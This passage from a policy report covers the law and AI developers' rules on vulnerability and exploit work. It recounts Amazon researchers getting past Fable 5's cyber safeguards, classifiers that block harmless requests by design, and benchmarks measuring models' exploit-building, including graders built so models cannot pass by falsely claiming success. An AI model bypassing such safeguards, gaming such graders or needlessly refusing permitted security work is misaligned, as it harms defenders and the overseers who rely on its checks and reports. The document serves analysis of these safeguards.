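ACE also does not apply if exporters know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission. A training exercise that helps a foreign company find and repair its weaknesses may qualify, but teaching a foreign group to exploit a flaw for offensive operations does not. BIS suggests asking who is receiving the training, why, and what they will do with it.

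### Whether a general AI model fits the entries

A model that can write exploits can "generate" intrusion software in the ordinary sense of the word. It is harder to say whether its developer specially designed or modified it to do so. Under US export rules, that depends on whether an item's development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled function. Software does not count as specially designed if its maker developed it for general purposes, without a particular commodity in mind.

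A model that drafts letters, translates and writes all kinds of software seems a poor fit for this test, because its ability to write exploits comes largely from the same skill that lets it write and repair other code. The case for control is stronger if a developer trains a version specifically on exploitation. It is stronger still for a system built around a model to turn known flaws into exploits, like the one that produced 948 Linux exploits. The entries would still not cover a model merely for being good at finding flaws, because BIS says information about discovering a vulnerability is not controlled.

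Legal commentators have concentrated on two other ways to bring a model under the rules. One is to give AI models their own entry. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says this could work in principle but is unlikely. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an entry for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration soon said it would not enforce it. BIS formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

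The other way is to control what a model writes. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already does this, because it defines controlled technology by the information itself, whether a person or a machine produced it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers ordinary questions about weapons and other defence articles. Every model gave information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category, though nobody built the items to check whether the answers were right. The article concludes that the developer is probably the exporter, and that being tricked by a user would not automatically excuse the developer from civil liability.

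Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, applies the same idea to hacking. He thinks a model's answer could arguably count as controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use software for cyberattacks. This reading is reasonable but fits the cyber entries awkwardly, because an answer explaining how to develop an exploit might need a licence, while a finished exploit would not. A developer that followed the entries literally could give a foreign user the exploit and withhold the explanation, which would do little for security.

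### Criminal law and intent

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, requires members to criminalise producing, selling, obtaining for use or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access. The person must act intentionally and without right, and must intend for someone to use the program to commit such an offence. Possessing such a program with that intent is also a crime. The article excludes work such as authorised testing, and members may opt out of much of the part about programs.

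The drafters chose the word "primarily" as a compromise between covering only programs made exclusively for crime, which they thought would make prosecution too difficult, and covering every program a criminal might use. They expected this wording to exclude most dual-use tools, and it would probably exclude a general AI assistant for the same reason. An exploit that the assistant writes might be covered, but a defender who uses it to test a repair would lack the criminal intent the article requires.

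The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mainly covers breaking into computers and damaging them, so writing an exploit and trying it on one's own machine is not normally an offence under it. Researchers have worried more about testing other people's systems. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, and work in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn mainly to make that kind of product or service, or its users, safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then demands money from the owner does not qualify.

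The policy helps researchers, but it does not change the law. It does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it. It also relies on facts that prosecutors can gather afterwards, such as whether the researcher reported the flaw or tried to sell it, whereas an AI assistant has to answer before any of that has happened.

### Reporting duties in China and the European Union

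China regulates information about the flaw itself. Under rules in force since 1 September 2021, makers of network products must report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. Finders may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix unless they have assessed with the maker whether early publication is necessary and told the authorities. They also may not give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

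The same rules forbid people to publish or provide programs designed specifically to exploit flaws and endanger network security. This is much closer to a ban on sharing exploits than anything in Wassenaar, although the words about endangering security leave some room to argue that defensive code is allowed. The rules also make it harder to separate a finder's duties to users from duties to the state. In December 2021 Chinese newspapers reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about Log4Shell. Alibaba's engineer had followed ordinary disclosure practice by reporting the flaw to Apache.

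The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products, but only once attackers are using them. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours after learning that a flaw is being exploited to send an early warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. Most of the Act's other duties, including having a coordinated disclosure policy, start on 11 December 2027.

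"Actively exploited" means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw on a system without the owner's permission. A working exploit made in a laboratory by a researcher or an AI model does not trigger the reporting duty. If a model finds 300 flaws in a company's product and nobody has attacked any of them, the company does not have to report them under this part of the EU law. Under the Chinese rules, the company would have to report all 300 within two days, giving the government details of many unpatched flaws. Both systems create a store of information that spies and criminals would like to steal, but the European one should be much smaller.

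### The order of 12 June 2026

None of these laws was written for a company that lets people around the world use a model on its own servers, but the US government used export law against one such company, Anthropic, in June 2026. The case involved two versions of the same underlying model, a successor to Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was for selected partners, and Fable 5 was a public version with additional safeguards against cyberattacks.

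On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to show advanced models to the government before release. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Using it, they got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's description as reported by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

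On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

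The letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for something that previously did not require one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually involving particular buyers. The breadth of this one was unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation on the risk that exports will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

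#### Two accounts of the danger

Administration officials said Anthropic had left them no choice. One told Politico that they had pleaded with the company for hours to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that another official blamed the company's "recklessness". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive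 had raised the matter with the White House (S&P Global, 2026).

Moussouris, who had read the Amazon researchers' paper, thought the order was misguided. She says their test used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted new flaws. She thinks removing the behaviour they found would make the model worse at repairing bugs and checking patches. About 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that other models could do similar work and that the order took the best tools away from defenders.

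Moussouris is well placed to judge the paper, but she is not neutral. Anthropic had shown it to her privately, and she signed the experts' letter. Her account suggests that the paper showed a failed safeguard but did not measure how much attackers would gain. A model that can find planted flaws may also find unknown ones, so the government had some reason for concern. But it has published no evaluation that would justify cutting off foreign users' access to both models, and Mythos 5 was not open to the public.

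#### Whether access is an export

The legal argument was mostly about what leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. BIS had also told security testers that running their tools from a US server for clients abroad was not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

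Commerce could answer that access to a model gradually gives away its technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because export rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States cover source code but not the finished program that a computer runs, even though experts can laboriously reconstruct the source code from the program. The essay also argues that the military intelligence clause fits badly, because it applies to a defined set of countries while the order applied to every foreign national.

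Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal framework "facially plausible". He thinks export controls fit model weights best, but controls on weights would affect foreign employees at Anthropic, not ordinary users. To justify blocking all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards were inadequate, which was in dispute. The critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary users, because BIS had told companies for years that remote access was outside its rules, and a private letter is a poor way to reverse that position.

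The order also restricted access by nationality, which was a strange criterion for a measure against hacking. It did not distinguish between finding a flaw and exploiting one, or between a defender and an attacker. It barred a Canadian maintainer from using Fable 5 to repair a program, but an American criminal could have kept using it if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality.

Four members of the House, two from each party, questioned the order in a letter of 18 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for identifying emerging technology, and whether it had tested other models against the same standard. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one. Legion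 LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. It dropped the case once the models were available again (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so no court decided whether the order was lawful.

#### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that talks had "yielded significant progress". The same day, OpenAI said it had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, so the government obtained a similar restriction without an order.

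Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the behaviour described in the Amazon report, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Thomas and colleagues report that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to inform the government of malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

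Officials have since described the episode as a precedent. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of models if companies did not follow the voluntary process. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in October that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Companies therefore have a reason to accept informal requests even when the government's legal power is doubtful.

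The November rule that removed the entry for model weights did not resolve that doubt. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop foreign users getting around chip controls through data centres in third countries. The rule requires a licence for the chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in places such as China. Because chips physically cross borders, BIS could restrict remote users without establishing that a conversation with an AI model is an export.

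## What AI developers' published policies allow and refuse

Export law mostly leaves AI companies to decide what their models will do with a software flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules on this, and each changed its rules several times in 2026. Both companies help anyone review and repair code but reserve most help with working exploits for organisations they have vetted. Their rules differ more on the steps between reviewing code and building a working exploit.

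OpenAI set up its vetting programme in February 2026, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" can come from someone who wants to repair the code or from someone who wants to break into a system that runs it. Limits on such requests had hindered honest work, so OpenAI loosened them for people and teams it had reason to trust. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software.

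### Anthropic's four categories

When Fable 5 launched, its classifiers covered offensive work in general, including searching for flaws, according to The Hacker News (2026). In July, after the government lifted its export order, Anthropic published a more precise list that sorts requests into four categories.

Anthropic's "prohibited use" category includes ransomware and other malware, destroying data, sabotaging power or water systems, and hiding an attack from antivirus software. Anthropic accepts that defenders regularly do some of these things, but it blocks them because they help attackers far more than defenders.

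"High-risk dual use" is work that imitates an attack but is routine for security professionals, such as penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission), bug bounty work and exploit development. Anthropic thinks legitimate cases differ from harmful ones in who does the work and with what authorisation. It decided to block the whole category on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it knew to be acting in good faith.

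The other two categories are mostly allowed. "Low-risk dual use" includes scanning systems that anyone can reach over the internet, and finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. "Benign use" includes writing secure code, fixing known flaws, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it, and asking about past vulnerabilities.

These categories only partly follow the steps from a flaw to an attack. Finding a flaw is high-risk or low-risk depending on how hard the flaw is to find, while developing an exploit is always high-risk. Anthropic puts "weaponization" in the same entry as exploit development, but it prohibits much of what weaponization involves, such as delivering malware and concealing it. There is no entry for a proof of concept, so a file that makes a program crash could count as part of finding the flaw or as the start of an exploit.

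Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from doing what it calls "high-uplift vulnerability finding", which means finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. If many models can find a flaw, attackers can find it too, so Fable may as well help a maintainer fix it. If only Fable can find it, someone who got past the safeguards would gain information they could not get elsewhere.

This reasoning is sensible but hard to put into practice. The classifier has to act before anyone knows how hard a flaw is to find. A request to check a file for memory errors reads the same whether the error is obvious or experts have missed it for ten years. The boundary also moves whenever another company releases a better model. Fable's users and attackers with the other model can then find the same flaws at about the same time, so maintainers who rely on Fable get no head start. Anthropic gives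 that head start to the vetted users of Mythos.

Anthropic makes no such comparison for exploits. It blocks automatic exploit generation because, it says, attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch. But there are some exploits that almost any model can write. After the Amazon researchers' report, which preceded the export order, Anthropic asked other models to demonstrate how to exploit the one flaw that Fable 5 had exploited. Every model it tested succeeded, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Under the standard Anthropic uses for finding flaws, Fable 5 could have been allowed to write that exploit.

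A stricter rule for exploits can still make sense. Almost everyone who maintains software needs to find flaws, but far fewer need exploits, so blocking exploits hinders fewer defenders. The rule does more harm if Hawkes is right that defenders write too few exploits to know which flaws are dangerous.

### Harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose

Every classifier lets some dangerous requests through and blocks some harmless ones. A developer can let fewer dangerous requests through by blocking anything that does not look clearly safe, but this also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic calls the requests it blocks out of caution the "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

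Suppose an administrator asks for help listing the services that her company's website exposes to the internet. This is low-risk dual use, a category in which Anthropic expects to allow many requests but says it still blocks "a large fraction" of them. She cannot tell from the category alone whether Fable will help her, because that also depends on the size of the margin.

When Fable's safeguards block a request, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes default blocks on those models for malicious work such as ransomware and for dual-use work such as exploiting flaws. The administrator may therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8, while someone who wants an exploit should be blocked again.

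The current public version is Fable 5.2, from 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation and routes such requests to Opus 4.8. In early tests, it blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, Anthropic has probably reduced the safety margin without changing the rule on exploits. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) directs organisations that need more access to apply for Mythos.

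### Source code, compiled programs and finished results

Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July with the same safeguards as Fable 5 except for one change, according to its *System Card* (2026). Anyone may use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which computers run. Anthropic's reason is that attackers more often work from compiled programs.

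A classifier can apply this rule more easily than one about difficulty or intent, because it can usually detect source code. But the rule only roughly separates attackers from defenders. The source code of projects like Log4j is public, so an attacker can search it as easily as a maintainer can. An outside researcher who wants to report a flaw in a commercial product often has only the compiled version. The rule does make it harder to compare the old and repaired versions of such a product, which is how the agents in CyberBinGym used patches.

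Training also limits Opus 5's ability to build exploits more than its ability to find flaws. SecurityWeek reports that the model finds flaws at a rate close to Mythos 5's but is considerably worse at developing exploits, and that Anthropic had avoided training it directly on offensive tasks. A user who got past Opus 5's safeguards would therefore gain less than one who got past Fable's. But Anthropic says the model's cyber skills come from general improvements, so the company may not be able to limit exploit ability this way for long.

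The company's later statements are less clear about source code. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says its public models, including Opus 5.5, "block most cyber work". Its help page for the same programme says people can use the public models to review code and patch known issues. Both statements can be true, but they leave unclear whether Opus 5.5 will search a project for unknown flaws, so a user would have to test it.

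Anthropic also shares what Mythos finds without giving users direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access and can try to steer the model towards harm. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning service for companies, choose code to scan and receive a list of flaws, each with severity and confidence ratings and a suggested fix. They cannot ask Mythos to write exploits for these flaws. Pogorelec notes that companies on the Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 in this way without joining the verification programme.

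Anthropic's service separates finding flaws from exploiting them better than a classifier does, because the user cannot ask for an exploit. But a precise description of a flaw and its fix also helps an attacker who has another model to write the exploit. Anthropic says the service is for code that the customer owns, but many companies keep copies of open-source projects alongside their own code, and a flaw in one company's copy is usually in everyone else's too.

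### Anthropic's access tiers

On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the single level of its verification programme with three tiers. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the conditions. The tiers apply to recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not to Fable, so users who need more than Fable allows have to switch to one of the other models.

| Tier | What Anthropic permits | Who can apply | What applicants must show |
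|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security operations, responding to break-ins, malware analysis, checking and ranking flaws | Individuals and organisations | Identity, a description of the work, basic account security |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, imitating real attackers, building offensive tools, developing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | A record of security work, background checks, tighter control of accounts and devices |
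| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, and work that Red Team Access does not allow |

An individual who applies for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. It asks much more of a company's own red team. The company must prove that it has a security programme, for example with a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also name the team's leader and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must show the team's skill through professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report.

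Firms that test other companies' systems can qualify with less paperwork. One recent CVE credit in the firm's own name can be enough, though Anthropic says meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval. The firm then needs separate permission to use Claude for clients. If its staff run the model, clients may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. The government therefore helps decide who may use Anthropic's models for the most dangerous work, without needing an export order. Existing members of Project Glasswing move to this tier.

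Anthropic prohibits some work in every tier, and its examples include mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which make a service unavailable), physical damage, extortion, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. In July it had also prohibited evading detection on Fable 5, and the earlier version of the programme blocked the whole prohibited category even for approved users. The current examples do not include evading detection, and Red Team Access covers imitating real attackers, which is hard to do realistically without trying to avoid detection. Anthropic seems to have loosened the rule for red teams, but its examples are not a complete list.

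### OpenAI's rule on authorisation and its access levels

OpenAI's basic rule concerns permission and purpose. At the end of November, the help page for Daybreak, OpenAI's security products, quoted the company's Cyber Abuse Policy, which forbids users to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system. The ban includes dual-use work carried out "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". This is close to criminal law and bounty rules, which also depend on the owner's permission.

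OpenAI's models usually cannot tell whether a user has permission, so the company also offers three levels of access. Everyone has standard access, which covers secure code review, patching and working out how somebody might attack a system. Daybreak Blue adds work such as triaging flaws, analysing malware and testing patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research.

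OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) launched two levels, Blue and Red, on 10 August, with exploit development mainly reserved for Red. It explains that a request can be stopped either by safeguards outside the model that screen what users ask for or by the model's own training to refuse. Blue removed the screening for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refused requests such as attacks on live systems. Red came with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to be better at finding unknown flaws and developing exploits.

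OpenAI tested how often its models completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login. Blue access barely raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate, from 1.5% with standard access to 2.0%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests.

GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue declined nearly every advanced request in one test, but the 2.0% figure does not mean that it refuses almost all exploit work. For the same launch, OpenAI also ran its own version of ExploitBench, which tests building exploits for V8. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue was willing to work on exploits in that test, and it did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber in runs of standard length. The two tests use very different requests, and OpenAI ran ExploitBench in isolated environments.

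Whether a model complies with a request can depend on the access level. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a program that bypasses a Mac's protection for saved browser data, without saying whose computer it was or whether the owner agreed. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, and the other models OpenAI compared refused. OpenAI's policy still requires authorisation, but with Red the model may no longer check the request for signs of it.

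Blue approval has become less useful since August. It still reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Astra, it reduces them only within an organisation that also has Red approval. On the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue has no effect and users need Red. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires its own approval on top of Red.

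OpenAI has also narrowed who can have Red. In August it offered both levels to approved individuals and organisations, but by the end of November it accepted only organisations for Red, with exceptions for a few individuals. An independent researcher who has passed all of OpenAI's checks for Blue therefore gets the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as someone who has passed none. Anthropic has instead widened access for individuals. Since October, those with Defense Access have been able to use Mythos, its strongest model for security work, though not for developing exploits.

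Both companies' choices are defensible. Attackers can do more damage with a more capable model, which is a reason to require more proof before reducing its safeguards. But attackers will eventually have models of similar strength, and a maintainer who works alone needs the best available model as much as a bank does.

### How the steps compare

The table compares these rules with the older ones for people. It is simplified in places because neither company organises its rules by these five steps.

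| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Older rules for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Fable 5 may find flaws that other widely available models can find; Opus 5 may search source code but not compiled programs | Standard access includes code review; Blue was launched to support flaw finding too | No general limit on one's own copy; BIS does not control information about finding flaws |
| Proof of concept | No entry in the July list; Defense Access covers checking flaws | Blue covers triaging flaws and testing patches, with reduced refusals on older models | CERT/CC accepts clear instructions instead; testers on live systems should stop once they have shown the flaw |
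| Exploit primitive | No separate rule; probably counts as exploit development | No separate rule; probably Red | No separate rule |
| Working exploit | Blocked by default; Red Team Access permits it | Mainly Red | Researchers may write one on their own computers; v8CTF pays for it |
| Weaponization | Largely prohibited on Fable 5; Red Team Access permits offensive tools for authorised tests | Red, for authorised work only | Exporting a delivery tool may need a licence; supplying one for use in crime can be an offence |

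AI developers' restrictions apply earlier than the older rules, which become strict when someone uses an exploit on another person's system or supplies it for a crime. A developer may never see that happen, so it restricts the writing of exploits. Fable may therefore refuse to write an exploit that anyone can already download.

Both companies are vaguest about proofs of concept and exploit primitives. This matters most for a flaw like Log4Shell, where a proof of concept is nearly an exploit. Someone with Defense Access could ask Mythos to check such a flaw, which is permitted, and end up with most of an attack.

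### A bounty hunter who works alone

Suppose a bug hunter who works alone wants to enter v8CTF, a Google programme that pays only for V8 exploits. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers her an access tier for developing one. Anthropic's Defense Access lets her use Mythos 5.2 to check the flaw, but Anthropic reserves exploit development for Red Team Access, which individuals cannot apply for. OpenAI advises teams that develop exploits to request its Red tier, which she cannot apply for either.

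A company in the same position can use its own bounty programme as part of its evidence for Red Team Access, although the hunters who find flaws for that programme cannot apply. A testing firm can offer a single CVE credit as evidence, while a hunter with fifty credits in her own name can get only Defense Access. She could register a company and earn a credit in its name, but she would also have to meet rules on background checks, devices and networks that are written for larger employers.

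An organisation has a public registration, staff who can check each other's work, and a reputation and contracts to lose, which are good reasons to trust it more than an individual. A passport proves only that its holder is a real person. But a firm can employ a dishonest tester, and many skilled researchers work alone. Giving firms better tools than individuals will probably move some exploit research into firms, whether or not their staff are more skilled or trustworthy.

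Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced capabilities. The companies can also quickly change who gets access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and an independent researcher lost the chance to apply for Daybreak Red within four months of its launch.

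Ordinary bug bounties raise fewer problems, because most of the work needs no full exploit and Anthropic permits independent bounty work in every tier. The policy is harder to apply when a tester needs a small exploit to show a flaw's impact, such as opening an invoice that belongs to her second test account. Anthropic permits Defense Access users to validate a flaw but not to develop an exploit, and this tester would be doing both.

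### Why developers check people and bounties list targets

A company that runs a bug bounty owns the systems being tested, so it can authorise an attack and watch its own logs for anyone who exceeds that permission. It does not need to know much about the tester.

An AI developer usually has no authority over the target. It sees a conversation and an account, and the account is easier to check. One identity check can cover thousands of requests, whereas checking targets would mean confirming the owner's permission for each new job. If something goes wrong, the developer can also trace the user and close the account. This is also why Anthropic normally requires people in the programme to let it keep their data.

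An identity check cannot show whether a user has permission to attack a particular system, so Anthropic and OpenAI rely on rules and promises for this. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone authorises every test, and OpenAI forbids Daybreak users from testing a system unless they own it or have explicit permission. An approved user who tested a system without permission would be easier to identify afterwards than an anonymous one, but the model might already have written the exploit.

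Identity checks also make approved accounts worth stealing, because a criminal could use a stolen login instead of applying. To guard against this, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September. Anthropic also requires organisations with Defense Access to replace the digital keys that connect their software to Claude at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will no longer allow long-lived keys in that tier.

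None of this works for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI predicted in February that many models with strong hacking abilities would soon be widely available, including open-weight ones. As these models improve, access checks on the leading companies' models will keep fewer capabilities from attackers, and Anthropic's rule will let Fable find more flaws, because other models will be able to find more of them too.

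For some work, an AI developer could check the target as well as the person. v8CTF would be a good place to try this, since Google publishes the rules and provides the target machine. The developer could let individuals build exploits with an AI agent in an environment that connects only to that machine. It would still have to decide whether to let them take the finished exploits out of that environment, because the same code might work against browsers without the patch.

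## Controlled tests of the step from crash to exploit

When an assistant will prove that a flaw is real but won't write the exploit, an attacker has to turn that proof into an exploit without its help. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how much of that work AI models can do. They give a model a known flaw in an isolated copy of a program, let it work for a fixed time or number of steps, and check how far it gets. In spring 2026, most models crashed targets much more often than they took them over. Claude Mythos Preview turned about half of its crashes into exploits, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on one of the tests.

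### Tests that stop at a crash or skip it

CyberGym, a test from 2025, covers 1,507 flaws in 188 software projects. A model receives the program's code and a description of the flaw, and succeeds if it writes an input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program. Lee and Brumley put the best early result at 20%. By June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had reached 85.6%, compared with 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8% for GPT-5.5, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

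Scores this high and this close together hardly separate the models. The research group Epoch AI points out in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that scores were near the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits.

BountyBench, also from 2025, draws on 40 bug bounties in 25 web systems. It has separate pass-or-fail tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching a flaw, so an agent can do well as a defender and badly as an attacker, or the reverse. But Lee and Brumley regard exploiting a web flaw as essentially a single step, in which the agent either reads the protected file or database, or it fails. That leaves no long series of intermediate steps where a weaker model would get stuck.

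Smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, have no crash stage either. In SCONE-bench, a test that Anthropic helped develop, a model must find a flaw in a contract and steal its funds in a simulation. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) used 12 cases that became public after the models' training data ended, and gave each model eight tries. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit every flaw. It took $35 million in simulated funds, and the next best model took about $20 million.

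### Where models stop in a browser engine

Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench to find out where a model gets stuck after reaching a flaw. For each of the 41 V8 flaws, the model gets the source code, the patch, a short description, compiled copies of the engine before and after the patch, and the usual tools. It does not get an input that triggers the flaw. It has 300 turns, each consisting of thinking followed by one use of a tool, and it makes three attempts. In the main results, a capability counts if the model showed it in any attempt.

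The 16 capabilities fall into five groups: reaching the repaired code, making the old version fail, gaining partial powers inside V8's sandbox, gaining them outside it, and taking control. Programs do all the grading. To test whether a model can read memory, for example, the grader hides a random number there and checks whether the model's code returns it. It repeats the test three times with memory arranged differently, so a model can't pass by claiming success or by copying an address from an earlier run. The grader gave no credit to 429 submissions that contained fixed addresses.

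The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which five of the nine models reached each stage.

| Model | Made the old version fail | Partial power inside the sandbox | Power outside the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
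| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |

The other four models triggered between 5 and 16 flaws, and only one of these models gained any power inside the sandbox. The better public models got well past a crash but stopped at the sandbox, so in terms of the five steps, they could often build an exploit primitive but not a working exploit.

Mythos Preview crossed the sandbox on 21 of the 35 flaws (60%) where it had gained power inside it, so Lee and Brumley's counts don't support their statement that it did so almost every time. It triggered 19 flaws without going on to run its own code, and on 14 of those it was stopped at the sandbox. The sandbox was still the biggest obstacle, even for the strongest model in the test.

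Mythos Preview's 123 attempts cost $204 each, or about $25,000 in total, which is roughly $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. That is far below the $10,000 prize v8CTF pays for exploiting a flaw from the same list. However, ExploitBench accepts an attack on the old version of V8, running in a test program without the rest of the browser.

The tools around a model also change its score. Lee and Brumley ran a second version of the test that reminded models to submit partial work and keep going. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained power inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws with the reminders and 18 without, and Cheng and colleagues count 21 different flaws across both versions. With OpenAI's own programming tool, Codex, GPT-5.5 did about as well as with the reminders, at $10 an attempt, and exploited the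 only flaw that any public model managed to exploit.

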